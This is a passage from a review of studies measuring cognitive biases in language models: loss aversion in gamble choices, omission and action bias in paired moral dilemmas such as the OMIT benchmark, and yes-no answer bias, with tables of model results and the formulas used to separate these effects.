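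The figure for Claude is less precise than it looks, because only seven pairs of gambles involve losses and they are widely spaced. In the sixth pair, option A is an even chance of winning $0.50 or losing $4, and option B is an even chance of winning $15 or losing $7. The seventh pair is the same except that the possible loss in option B is $5. If value is proportional to money, a model that switches from A in the sixth pair to B in the seventh could have any lambda between 4.8 and 14.5, and the method uses the midpoint. With the curvature that Jia and colleagues estimated for Claude, the midpoint is about 9.2, the highest lambda they report for it. Switching two pairs earlier gives about 3.0, the lowest they report for it.

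The prompt also hid any inconsistency, because the model had to name the last pair in which it would take option A instead of choosing between A and B in each pair. It therefore could not switch back and forth, as the weaker models did in Ross and colleagues' test. It also could not take the same option throughout, because the only allowed answers were 1 to 6.

### Newer models and the case against prospect theory

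Some of the most recent estimates are close to 1. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), lambda ranged from 0.88 to 1.59 across nine models. The two models studied most closely had values of 1.07 to 1.28 (Kimi K2.5) and 1.005 to 1.04 (GPT-5 nano). Both models' values are statistically different from 1 but far below the 1992 figure of 2.25 and the 1.96 from a recent meta-analysis of human studies. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which used 50-50 gambles between a gain and a loss, versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 that reason before answering also had values of about 1. Kraishan's data show reversed loss aversion.

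Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, found no such agreement. They gave seven models the same kind of lists that Jia and colleagues used, but asked about each pair separately, 256 times. They also measured how well prospect theory described the answers. In the table, the average error is the gap between the predicted and actual share of safe choices. The pseudo-R² measures how much better the theory predicts choices than random guessing does, where 0 means no improvement. They considered a fit reliable if the error was at most 0.20 and the pseudo-R² at least 0.10.

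| Model | Lambda | Average error | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.332 | 0.092 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 0.155 | 0.132 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.01 | 0.047 | 0.116 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.91 | 0.257 | 0.067 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.21 | 0.161 | 0.225 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 4.00 | 0.115 | 0.206 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.50 | 0.134 | 0.225 |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B failed both criteria. Judged by lambda alone, the 14B model would look the most human in the table, because its 1.91 is closest to the human figure of 2.63 that Wang and colleagues use. Qwen2.5 7B passed with the smallest error, but its lambda of 0.01 would mean that losses hardly affect its choices. Wang and colleagues treat that value as a sign of irregular choices rather than a stable preference. GPT-5 Mini's estimate is exactly 4.000, which may also be a limit of the search rather than a measured preference.

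*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) found that neither prospect theory nor the older expected utility theory, which has no loss aversion, matched the preferences of Google's Gemma 2 9B over gambles with three possible outcomes. However, the comparison used prospect theory with fixed parameters, including the exponent of 0.88 estimated from people's choices. The result is therefore good evidence that Gemma does not choose like a typical person, but weaker evidence that no version of prospect theory would fit.

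Payne takes the opposite view in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025). He tested five models on newly written scenarios and concluded that prospect theory does emerge in them, though how it shows up depends on how the scenario and its options are described. He argues that human language carries these habits of judgment and that models acquire them with it. He also gave the models the mathematics of the decision without a story, to separate the effect of language from that of the numbers.

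Part of this disagreement comes from what it means for prospect theory to "fit" a model's choices. Choosing by expected value is a special case of prospect theory in which lambda and the exponents are 1 and the probabilities are undistorted. The theory can therefore fit a model well even if the model has no loss aversion. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, prospect theory gave the best fit for eight of the nine models, although their choices mostly followed expected value. One reason is that the models favoured the sure option when two options had the same expected value, which an expected-value rule cannot explain. The better fit supports prospect theory as a description of the choices, but not the claim that the models are as loss-averse as people.

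Other risk preferences also vary between models. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), GPT and Gemini were more risk-averse than people, while Claude and DeepSeek were strongly risk-seeking. The task involved betting on red boxes or boxes of another colour, and the fitted function included a preference for red. Gemini strongly preferred red, and DeepSeek preferred the other colour equally strongly. If the function had left out colour, some of these colour preferences could have been counted as risk preferences.

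### When a fitted lambda means something

Fitting a utility function produces a lambda for almost any set of choices, including random ones. In *Sparks of Rationality*, several models that answered without first reasoning became more willing to accept a gamble as the possible loss grew. No positive lambda can describe that behaviour, and the paper treats it as a failure to represent the task. A basic check is therefore whether a model becomes less willing to gamble as the possible loss grows.

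The gambles must also be able to reveal lambda. Most fits assume that a model sometimes picks the option with the lower value, and they use a formula such as

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta\,(U_A - U_B)}}$$

where $U_A$ and $U_B$ are the values of the two options and $\theta$ (theta) measures how decisive the model is. At 0 it chooses at random, and at high values it nearly always takes the better option. If every outcome is a loss, lambda multiplies both $U_A$ and $U_B$, so the formula depends only on theta times lambda. A lambda of 2 with a theta of 1 gives the same predictions as a lambda of 1 with a theta of 2. As *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) points out, such gambles cannot separate loss aversion from decisiveness. A gamble that mixes a gain with a loss, like the coin toss, can separate them. Wang and colleagues used mixed gambles, but their formula leaves out theta, which amounts to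 setting it to 1. Differences in decisiveness between models may therefore have affected their estimates of lambda and curvature.

If lambda is a stable preference, it should also stay the same when the gambles are reworded. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing numerical probabilities with words. To match words to numbers, they offered each model a choice between a prize with a stated probability and the same prize with, say, a "somewhat unlikely" chance, and found the probability at which the model picked each option half the time. They then reran the gambles with the matching words. Risk preference stayed fairly stable for most models, but lambda shifted more, and in some cases the estimates for smaller models hit the limits of the search. Larger models were steadier, though not fully stable. The shift in lambda is a failure of invariance, because the words were roughly equivalent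 to the numbers in each model's own choices. The study had no human comparison group, so people might show the same shift.

A lambda near 1 is also ambiguous because a model can produce it by calculating expected values. Some prompts even supply the expected value. Ross and colleagues' sample prompt describes a gamble with a 10% chance of losing $50 and a 90% chance of losing $100, then states that its expected value is −$95, so a model can answer by comparing each sure loss with that number. Wang and colleagues instead turned off reasoning in the open models and told GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash not to calculate expected values, because the original experiments asked people for quick, intuitive answers. These restrictions may explain some of the gap between their estimates and the values near 1, and their results for GPT-5 Mini may not describe how it behaves when allowed to calculate.

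Both kinds of test are useful, but they measure different things. Tests that allow calculation give results close to what a user would get when asking about an investment with known odds. Most personal decisions, such as whether to leave a secure job, don't come with probabilities or dollar values, and a model that is neutral about losses in a lottery could still give losses extra weight in such decisions. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) report that larger and more advanced models answer questions of preference more like people do, which is hard to reconcile with a general move towards a lambda of 1.

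### Choosing and predicting what people choose

A model could choose between gambles by expected value and still predict that people choose differently. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, compared the two kinds of response using 9,831 problems from a large collection of human choices between gambles. In one task, the model predicted a participant's choice. In another, it simulated a participant and was asked what "you" would choose.

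When GPT-4o reasoned step by step to predict people's choices, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the option that had the higher expected value. People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that option and only about 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. GPT-4o's simulated choices had a correlation of 0.90 with the higher-value option, so it chose largely by expected value and predicted that people would do the same. When asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, it gave less rational answers that were closer to what people had chosen.

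The pattern depends on the step-by-step reasoning. Without it, GPT-4o's predictions correlated at only 0.28 with expected value and 0.48 with people's choices. An analysis of GPT-4 Turbo's answers suggests that the model sometimes ignored the probabilities altogether when it didn't reason step by step.

People also expect others to be closer to risk-neutral than they are, according to research by Faro and Rottenstreich that Liu and colleagues cite. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues had models judge how strongly a choice shows that someone likes an item. For example, choosing one sweet over two others is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is on offer. GPT-4o's ranking of 47 such choices correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking, and both rankings were close to what one would infer by assuming that the chooser is rational. The models may therefore have picked up a common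 human belief about how people choose. The researchers had no human predictions for the same gambles, so it is unclear whether the models exaggerate this belief.

The distinction also affects how to read the earlier studies. Chen and colleagues told GPT-3.5 both to act as a human decision maker and to use its own best judgment, so it is unclear whose preferences they measured. In a second version of their experiment, Jia and colleagues described a person of a certain age, sex and education and told the model to consider how such a person decides. Claude's average lambda fell from 6.32 to 2.60, while GPT-4 Turbo's barely changed. The researchers treat this as an effect of demographic details on the model's decisions, but the new prompt also changed the task from making a choice to predicting someone else's.

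Ross and colleagues had GPT-4 play a teenager, a middle-aged person or a senior citizen, and separately had it advise a person of each age. It was less loss-averse when playing a teenager or a senior citizen than when it had no role. When giving advice, it recommended less loss aversion to senior citizens than to the other two groups.

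## Omission and action biases in paired moral dilemmas

Moral dilemmas rarely come with odds and sums of money, so a language model's preference for action or inaction can more easily determine its answer than in a gamble. How often a model recommends doing nothing is a poor measure of that preference.

Most published dilemmas tie each moral view to either acting or not acting. In the footbridge problem, pushing a large man in front of a runaway trolley would save five workers. If a model answers "no", it may object to killing the man, or it may prefer not to intervene in general. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* describes the same problem in research on people, where the standard dilemmas don't separate moral views from a general tendency to act or hold back.

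*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet on 12 scenarios from earlier human studies. Both models favoured the greater good in some scenarios and a moral rule in others. One scenario asks whether to take your own son off a ventilator to save five patients, and another asks whether to lie on a résumé. Answering "no" means inaction in both, but refusing to lie on a résumé is ordinary honesty. Without mirror images of the scenarios, the share of "do nothing" answers would depend heavily on which scenarios the researchers picked.

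### The injured deer

A dilemma's mirror image keeps the same outcomes but swaps which one follows from doing nothing. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song et al., 2026) illustrates this with a driver who has hit and badly injured a deer, and a friend in the car who knows how to kill it humanely. In the action frame, the friend waits for the driver's decision, and the question is whether the driver will have the friend kill the deer. In the omission frame, the friend will kill the deer unless the driver objects, and the question is whether the driver will stop the friend.

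A model answers each version in a separate conversation, which gives four possible pairs of answers.

| Have the friend kill the deer? | Stop the friend? | What happens to the deer | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | It dies quickly both times | Consistent preference for killing it |
| No | Yes | It goes on suffering both times | Consistent preference against killing it |
| No | No | It suffers in the first version and dies quickly in the second | Omission bias |
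| Yes | Yes | It dies quickly in the first version and suffers in the second | Action bias |

A model that opposes killing animals and a model that avoids intervening both answer "no" to the first question, so only the second question distinguishes them.

Lee and colleagues compute three rates over a set of such pairs: the share with omission bias ($O$), the share with action bias ($A$) and the share with a consistent preference ($C$). The three add up to 1. They also show why counting "do nothing" answers fails even when the researcher has both versions. Every pair with omission bias contains two such answers and every consistent pair contains one, so

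$$\text{share of inaction} = O + \frac{C}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{O - A}{2}$$

Omission bias and action bias cancel out in the overall share of answers that choose inaction. In Lee and colleagues' data, GPT-4o and xAI's Grok 4.3 both chose inaction in about 49% of their answers, but GPT-4o favoured the same outcome in both versions of 85% of the dilemmas, compared with 73% for Grok 4.3.

### Comparing models with people

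Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) made the best-known comparison with people in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They asked four chat models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) either to advise someone or to answer as a person would. In Study 1, the models and a representative sample of 285 Americans answered 13 moral dilemmas, which set costs and benefits against a moral rule, and nine collective-action problems, which set self-interest against the good of a group. Dolan (2025) gives examples in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, including whether to allow medically assisted suicide, whether to expose unethical practices and whether to save water in a drought.

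In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did. Dolan adds that they did so whether or not the action would break a moral rule. A model that was only trying to follow rules would have chosen whichever option didn't break one.

The models also looked more altruistic than people in the collective-action problems, but much of this may be the same preference for inaction. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time on average when it meant carrying on as before. In one example, a person hates their job but helps many people by doing it, so staying is both altruistic and a form of inaction.

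If the two kinds of problem were equally common, the models would have chosen the altruistic option about 75% of the time overall, compared with 50% for people. The whole difference would come from problems in which altruism meant doing nothing. If the models were more altruistic than people in general, they should also have chosen the altruistic option more often than people when it required action.

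In a preregistered second study, Cheung and colleagues compared the models with 474 new participants on reworded but logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas. The omission bias appeared again, and most of the models were also biased towards answering "no".

Study 3, also preregistered, had 491 participants and used everyday dilemmas adapted from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour. 404 Media illustrates the result with a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. A model might answer "no" both when asked whether you should leave the call to help and when asked whether you should stay on it, which is yes-no bias rather than omission bias. The gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models.

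The models also showed omission bias in these everyday dilemmas, but according to Dolan, people did not. That is plausible, because human omission bias varies a lot between scenarios. "Amplified" is not quite the right word for Study 3, since people showed little bias there. In a fourth study, Cheung and colleagues traced the models' biases to the training that turns a base model into a chat model.

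### How OMIT selects its dilemmas

Thirteen dilemmas are too few to compare models in detail. Lee and colleagues' benchmark, OMIT, has 218 pairs. They took 680 scenarios without a clear right answer from MoralChoice, an existing collection, and had GPT-5 write both versions of each. They told GPT-5 to keep the people and the two outcomes the same in both, so the friend who is about to kill the deer in one version stands by in the other. They also told it not to make the person about to act a boss or commander, because a model might then answer "no" out of obedience. After removing scenarios that did not fit the format, they had 657 pairs.

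They then selected the dilemmas that they expected to reveal the most bias. GPT-4.1 mini answered both versions of every dilemma in five roles, each with its own moral theory:

- a utilitarian, who looks for the greatest total well-being
- a Kantian, who asks whether everyone could follow the same rule
- a virtue ethicist, who asks what a person of good character would do
- a care ethicist, who starts from relationships and the needs of vulnerable people
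- a contractualist, who looks for grounds that nobody could reasonably reject

A dilemma entered the benchmark only if at least one role consistently favoured one outcome and at least one other consistently favoured the opposite. The deer dilemma would qualify if, for example, the utilitarian wanted the deer killed in both versions and the Kantian wanted it left alive in both. Lee and colleagues reasoned that a choice is hard when moral theories disagree on it, and that this difficulty may push a model towards inaction.

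The selection worked, as the average omission-bias rate across the eight models in the main test was 30% on the chosen dilemmas, compared with 17% on a random sample of all 657 and 12% on a random sample of the rejected ones. Picking the longest dilemmas instead made no reliable difference, and picking those with the most kinds of harm raised the rate only slightly. OMIT's rates therefore describe unusually contested dilemmas, and a model that scores 30% on OMIT would probably score much lower on a broader mix.

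No people answered the OMIT dilemmas, so the benchmark can compare models with one another but cannot show that any of them has a stronger omission bias than people do. It also relies on GPT-5 to keep the two dilemmas in each pair equivalent, and errors in GPT-5's rewriting could be mistaken for bias in the models being tested.

### Results by model

In the main test, the models had to answer "yes" or "no" without giving reasons. The table includes the eight main models and five that Lee and colleagues tested as a supplement.

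| Model | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (supplement) | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
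| DeepSeek Chat (supplement) | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o (supplement) | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |
| Grok 4.3 (supplement) | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| GLM-4.6 (supplement) | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |

A model that flipped a coin for every answer would show 25% omission bias, 25% action bias and 50% consistency. Gemma 3 12B was consistent in only 44% of the pairs, and it chose inaction in 77% of its answers. If it had chosen inaction at that rate in both versions, regardless of the outcomes, it would have been consistent in about 35% of the pairs (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). The actual figure is nine percentage points higher, so the outcomes had only a modest influence on its answers.

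The number in each open model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. In all three families, the larger model had less omission bias. The rate fell from 55.0% to 29.8% for Gemma, from 49.1% to 11.0% for Llama and from 27.4% to 16.5% for Qwen. All three larger models also gave more consistent answers, so they did not just swap omission bias for action bias. For Llama, consistency rose from 45.9% to 84.4% while action bias barely changed.

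Three pairs of models are weak evidence for a general rule. Lee and colleagues point out that larger and smaller versions may also differ in their training data and tuning. Llama 3.1 70B still had a rate of 11%, so greater size had not removed the bias in that family. The Qwen decrease is the least certain, since the confidence intervals for its two models (22% to 34% and 12% to 22%) meet at 22%.

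A model with a low omission-bias rate can still be inconsistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash has the lowest omission-bias rate of the eight main models, at 6.3%, but it showed action bias in 22.7% of the dilemmas, choosing to intervene in both versions. Llama 3.1 70B has a higher omission-bias rate than Gemini but is more consistent. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 also show more action bias than omission bias, though the difference is small for GPT-4o.

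GPT-4o's slight lean towards action in OMIT is difficult to reconcile with Cheung and colleagues' findings. Their four models, including GPT-4o, chose altruistic inaction 99.25% of the time on average, so each must have chosen it at least 97% of the time. The two studies used different dilemmas and prompts. In the example pair that Lee and colleagues gave GPT-5 to imitate, the text states what will happen under either answer, which may help a model keep track of the outcome. Running both sets of dilemmas with the same prompt would show whether this explains the difference.

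### Four prompts for reducing the bias

Lee and colleagues also tried four ways of making the eight main models think before answering. In the first, they simply told the model to reason step by step. In the second, the model gave a tentative answer, made the strongest case for the opposite and answered again. In the third, it gave a tentative answer, imagined the same situation with the default reversed and then returned to the original question. In the fourth, it stated a general moral principle before turning to the specific question.

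| Prompt | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Reason step by step | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| Argue against a tentative answer | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Imagine the reversed default | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |
| State a principle first | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |

The third prompt is the most surprising failure, because it instructs the model to make the comparison that reveals the bias. Omission bias rose in all eight models. Llama 3.1 8B chose inaction in both versions of 96% of the dilemmas.

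Lee and colleagues think the order of the steps is responsible. The two prompts that made things worse both have the model give a tentative answer first, and an early "no" may bias the rest of its reasoning toward justifying that answer. This is plausible, but the prompts also differ in other ways. A direct test would keep all the steps and change only the position of the tentative answer.

Llama 3.1 8B also skews the average for the principle-first prompt, which raised that model's omission bias from 49% to 90%. Without it, the average omission-bias rate is 11% for both the principle-first and the step-by-step prompts, and the principle-first prompt gives slightly more consistent answers (76% against 74%). The principle-first prompt may suit models that can apply a principle to a specific case, which Llama 3.1 8B may be too weak to do.

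Reasoning can help a model choose consistently, as in a dilemma where a doctor's colleague is illegally giving free medicine to poor patients. When Llama 3.1 70B answered immediately, it declined to report the colleague in one version, so the patients kept their medicine. In the other version, it declined to withdraw a report that was about to go out, so they probably lost it. With step-by-step reasoning, the model weighed the patients' need for the medicine in both versions and let the supply continue both times.

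Step-by-step reasoning made Llama 3.1 70B less consistent overall. It cut the model's omission bias from 11.0% to 8.7% but raised its action bias from 4.6% to 16.5%, so consistency fell from 84.4% to 74.8%. Gemma 3 12B became more consistent with step-by-step reasoning, rising from 44.0% to 67.0%. Its omission bias fell from 55.0% to 9.6%, which outweighed a rise in action bias from almost nothing to 23.4%.

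Lee and colleagues followed 517 cases in which a model had shown omission bias when answering immediately. After step-by-step reasoning, 270 became consistent, 174 still showed omission bias and 73 switched to action bias. Models named a moral theory or a principle of medical ethics in 38% of the cases that became consistent and 44% of those that switched to action bias. Mentioning a principle is therefore not evidence that the model applied it the same way to both versions of a dilemma.

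### Inaction in the Moral Machine dilemmas

In OMIT, doing nothing always means answering "no", so a model biased towards that word would appear to have omission bias. A choice between two descriptions avoids this problem. Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, used such choices to test 52 models on dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an experiment about self-driving cars that had earlier collected people's answers. In each dilemma, a car cannot avoid an accident, and the model picks one of two outcomes, "Case 1" or "Case 2". A program varies who is at risk, including their number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether the car stays on course or swerves. Most older models answered 50,000 dilemmas and most newer ones 10,000.

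Ahmad and Takemoto estimated how much each feature changes the probability that the model picks an outcome, averaged over all the other features. For example, if a model picks outcomes that require swerving in 45% of cases and outcomes that follow from staying on course in 55%, its preference for inaction is the difference, 0.10.

Placing the characters at random serves the same purpose as pairing each dilemma with its mirror image. A model that always chooses to save the larger group will swerve in some dilemmas and stay on course in others, so the effect of that preference should cancel out over thousands of dilemmas. But the method measures only an average bias, so omission bias in some dilemmas can still offset action bias in others.

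Ahmad and Takemoto found that the GPT-4 models had stronger preferences than people for saving humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, women over men, pedestrians over passengers and people who obey the law over those who do not. The one notable reversal of human preferences was a slight preference for saving people who are overweight. Inaction is not among the main differences from people that they describe for the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. Their study included versions of GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, which Cheung and colleagues had also tested. A strong bias towards inaction when giving advice may therefore be much weaker when a model compares two accidents side by side.

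Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral dilemmas depend heavily on how the options are presented. They found that even replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" changed the answers, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments do not hold up. Ahmad and Takemoto used the "Case 1" and "Case 2" labels throughout their Moral Machine experiments, so their results are weak evidence about inaction in any other format.

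### Doing harm and allowing it

Calling it a bias to choose inaction in both versions assumes that only the outcome should matter, which many moral philosophers reject. Under the doctrine of doing and allowing, doing harm is harder to justify than allowing the same harm. Someone who accepts this doctrine could refuse to kill one patient for organs that would save five others, and still think it very bad that the five will die.

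The paired design cannot settle this disagreement. It swaps the outcomes, but in both versions the agent who does nothing only allows something to happen. Two "no" answers can show that a model's choice does not depend on the outcome, but not that this is a mistake. Lee and colleagues say that their omission-bias rate does not imply that either action or inaction is morally better.

Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, argue that correcting a bias requires a moral choice about what should replace it. They also deny that inaction is neutral. If a self-driving car stays on course and hits three pedestrians when it could have turned and hit one, it has still taken a side. Their argument is therefore a reason not to treat a model's choice to do nothing as either a safe default or an obvious error.

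However, the doctrine does not justify a general preference for inaction, because it counts only against harmful acts. For example, a supporter of the doctrine would probably refuse to remove one patient from a ventilator to save five others. In the reversed version, a colleague is about to remove the patient, and the supporter could well intervene, since preventing a killing is very different from committing one. Both answers would protect the same patient, and OMIT would count them as consistent. The supporter would stand by in both versions only if they believed that stopping the colleague also does harm, in this case to the five.

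In some of OMIT's dilemmas, the doctrine gives even less reason to choose differently between the two versions. In the example pair for GPT-5, you are short of money and have promised to repay an old debt to a relative who is now rich. One version asks whether you will start the repayment, and the other asks whether you will cancel a transfer due to go out tomorrow. Answering "no" to both means breaking the promise in the first version and keeping it in the second. Failing to pay breaks the promise whether you never arranged the transfer or cancelled it, so the difference between doing and allowing does little to justify the different choices.

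Models preferred inaction even when acting would not break a moral rule, which also suggests something broader than the doctrine. So does the fact that step-by-step reasoning removed most of Gemma 3 12B's omission bias, which should not have happened if the model had been applying a principle about harm.

Choosing inaction twice might also be defensible because the two versions may contain different information. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that advises letting scheduled surgery go ahead but not arranging the same surgery when nobody has scheduled it. They stipulate that the patient's condition is the same, but in real life a scheduled operation usually means that a doctor has recommended it. OMIT doesn't let people with authority over the agent be the ones about to act, but its instructions allow hospital ethics committees and court procedures in that role. Leaving their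 decision in place may be reasonable deference to people who have already considered the case.

Choosing inaction in both versions can also be defended if the model regards the two outcomes as equally good. This defence applies especially to OMIT because Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas on which moral theories disagree, where a model is most likely to see little difference between the outcomes. Spranca and colleagues largely avoided the problem in their infection scenario by making one option measurably riskier. A paired test for models could do the same, then widen the gap between the outcomes until the model stops choosing inaction. The size of that gap would show how much harm the model accepts to avoid acting.

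## Yes-no bias: separating a model's verdict from the form of the question

OMIT confounds "no" with inaction, which is one case of a wider problem with yes-or-no tests. A "yes" may reflect the model's verdict on the proposal, a bias toward the word "yes", or a bias toward the option printed first, which is usually "yes". A single question cannot show which of these determined the answer.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated a model's verdict from the form of the question by asking about each dilemma in many versions that varied one feature at a time. The study used 20 dilemmas, 19 of them copied word for word from Cheung and colleagues' materials. Each dilemma offers a choice between breaking a moral rule for the greater good and following the rule. The study tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, eight of them at more than one reasoning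 setting, for a total of 23 configurations. It collected about 1.35 million answers.

### Stance and bias from a pair of questions

The basic unit is a pair of questions about the same course, such as "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?", with the rest of the prompt unchanged. A model that supports the course should say "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. Let $p_+$ be the rate at which the model endorses the course when "yes" expresses endorsement, and $p_-$ the rate when "no" expresses it. Then

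$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

Here $z$ measures the model's stance, from −1 (always against the course of action) to 1 (always for it), and $b$ measures its bias towards "yes" (positive) or "no" (negative). A consistent model has a $b$ of 0.

Suppose a model says "yes" to 30% of the approval questions and "no" to 80% of the opposition questions. Then $p_+$ is 0.3 and $p_-$ is 0.8, so $z$ is 0.1 and $b$ is −0.5. Someone who asked only about approval would conclude that the model opposes the course, 70 to 30, while someone who asked only about opposition would conclude that it favours the course, 80 to 20. Over both questions, the model endorses the course 55% of the time, a slight lean in favour, and has a strong bias towards "no".

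The bias also determines the overall share of "yes" answers, which is $(1 + b)/2$, or 25% in the example. A consistent model answers "yes" exactly half the time because, whichever course it favours, exactly one question in each pair calls for a "yes".

A very strong yes-no bias can hide a model's stance. A model that says "no" to everything has a $p_+$ of 0 and a $p_-$ of 1, so its $z$ is 0, the same as for a model with no opinion. Huang therefore also measured stance without yes-or-no questions, by having each model rate the acceptability of the two courses of action on numerical scales. The difference between the two ratings, called $\theta$ (theta), also runs from −1 to 1. Over 24 versions of the rating question, a model's $\theta$ for a dilemma typically varied by about 0.14, while the yes-no bias reached 0.91.

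### The word and its position

A pull towards "no" could come from the word itself or from its usual place at the end of "yes or no". Huang printed the options in both orders to find out. If $d_{yf}$ is the bias with "yes" first and $d_{nf}$ the bias with "no" first, then

$$d_{yf} = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}(d_{yf} - d_{nf})}_{\text{position}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}(d_{yf} + d_{nf})}_{\text{word}}$$

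A model's tendency to avoid the word "yes" lowers both biases equally, so it remains in their sum but cancels in their difference. A tendency to choose whichever answer comes last favours "no" in one order and "yes" in the other, so it cancels in the sum.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking off had the largest bias, −0.91, made up of −0.70 for the word and −0.21 for the position. This implies a bias of −0.49 when "no" came first. The model said "yes" about 5% of the time when "yes" came first and about 25% when "no" did, while a consistent model would say it half the time in both orders. The exact size of the bias is uncertain because only 43% of the planned sets of four matched answers were complete and readable. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of −0.74, split more evenly between word (−0.40) and position (−0.33).

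In the yes-or-no questions, both Gemini models leaned towards the first option, while every Claude model with a sizeable position effect leaned towards the last. The direction could also change within a single model when other labels replaced "yes" and "no".

Presenting options in an unbalanced order can make a model appear to have a moral preference that it doesn't have. Oh and Demberg showed this with an earlier Moral Machine study by Takemoto, in which the program that generated the dilemmas did not balance the order of the options. In 24,805 dilemmas, the choice was between swerving and staying on course, and the same one always came first. A model that always picked "Case 1" would have appeared to have an absolute preference about swerving. It would also have appeared to favour saving more people, because that option came first three times as often as second. When Oh and Demberg rebalanced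 the dilemmas, some of the models' apparent preferences disappeared.

### Attachment to the affirmative answer

Balancing the order of the options doesn't separate a preference for the word "yes" from a preference for its meaning. To do this, Huang replaced the words with letters, so a prompt might end by telling the model to answer "A" for yes or "B" for no. The study varied which letter meant "yes", which option came first and whether the question asked about approval or opposition, giving eight versions. Any remaining preference for the letter that means "yes" is a bias toward the affirmative verdict.

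OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, run without reasoning, had the strongest attachment to the affirmative verdict. With letters as answer labels, the attachment was +0.42 (95% interval 0.27 to 0.58). The model chose the letter for "yes" in about 71% of its answers, with a rate of 57% when asked whether it approved and 85% when asked whether it opposed. It would still have passed an ordinary test with reversed questions, because its yes-no bias was −0.08 and the word component −0.03, neither clearly different from zero. The attachment also appeared with other labels, such as numerals and plus and minus signs, and at all three reasoning settings.

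Huang's explanation is that the yes-or-no format hides the bias. A model that tends to affirm things but also to avoid the word "yes" would look balanced, because the two tendencies cancel out. However, letter labels may also create a bias. The repetitions with other labels do not rule this out, since all of them tell the model to answer in a code.

The attachment also depends on how the question is reversed. Cheung and colleagues asked about two complementary actions, so that "yes" meant breaking the rule in one question and following it in the other, rather than swapping "approve" for "oppose". When Huang rewrote the questions in this style, Luna's attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13, which is not clearly different from zero, and a pull of −0.29 towards the word "no" appeared. Sonnet 4.5's pull towards "no" grew from −0.70 to −0.85.

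Random variation is unlikely to have caused Luna's change. When Huang sent the identical prompt again days later, Luna gave a different answer about 14% of the time, but these changes nearly cancelled out in its average stance. The +0.42 therefore describes Luna's answers to one style of question, not a fixed trait of the model.

### Why clear-cut dilemmas hide a bias

A model that is certain about a dilemma will give the same verdict however the question is worded. Huang describes this with the formula

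$$p_\pm = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

where $m$ is the model's susceptibility, meaning how far the form of the question shifts its stance, and $s$ is how gradually its answers change as the stance changes. A model with a small $s$ switches abruptly from "always against" to "always for". The table applies the formula to an invented model with an $m$ of −0.3 and an $s$ of 0.2.

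| Stance ($\theta$) | $p_+$ | $p_-$ | Bias ($b$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (undecided) | 0.182 | 0.818 | −0.635 |
| 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.982 | −0.251 |
| 0.9 (almost certain) | 0.953 | 0.998 | −0.045 |

The susceptibility is the same in every row, but the measured bias is almost zero in the last row. A test with only easy dilemmas would therefore make this model look unbiased.

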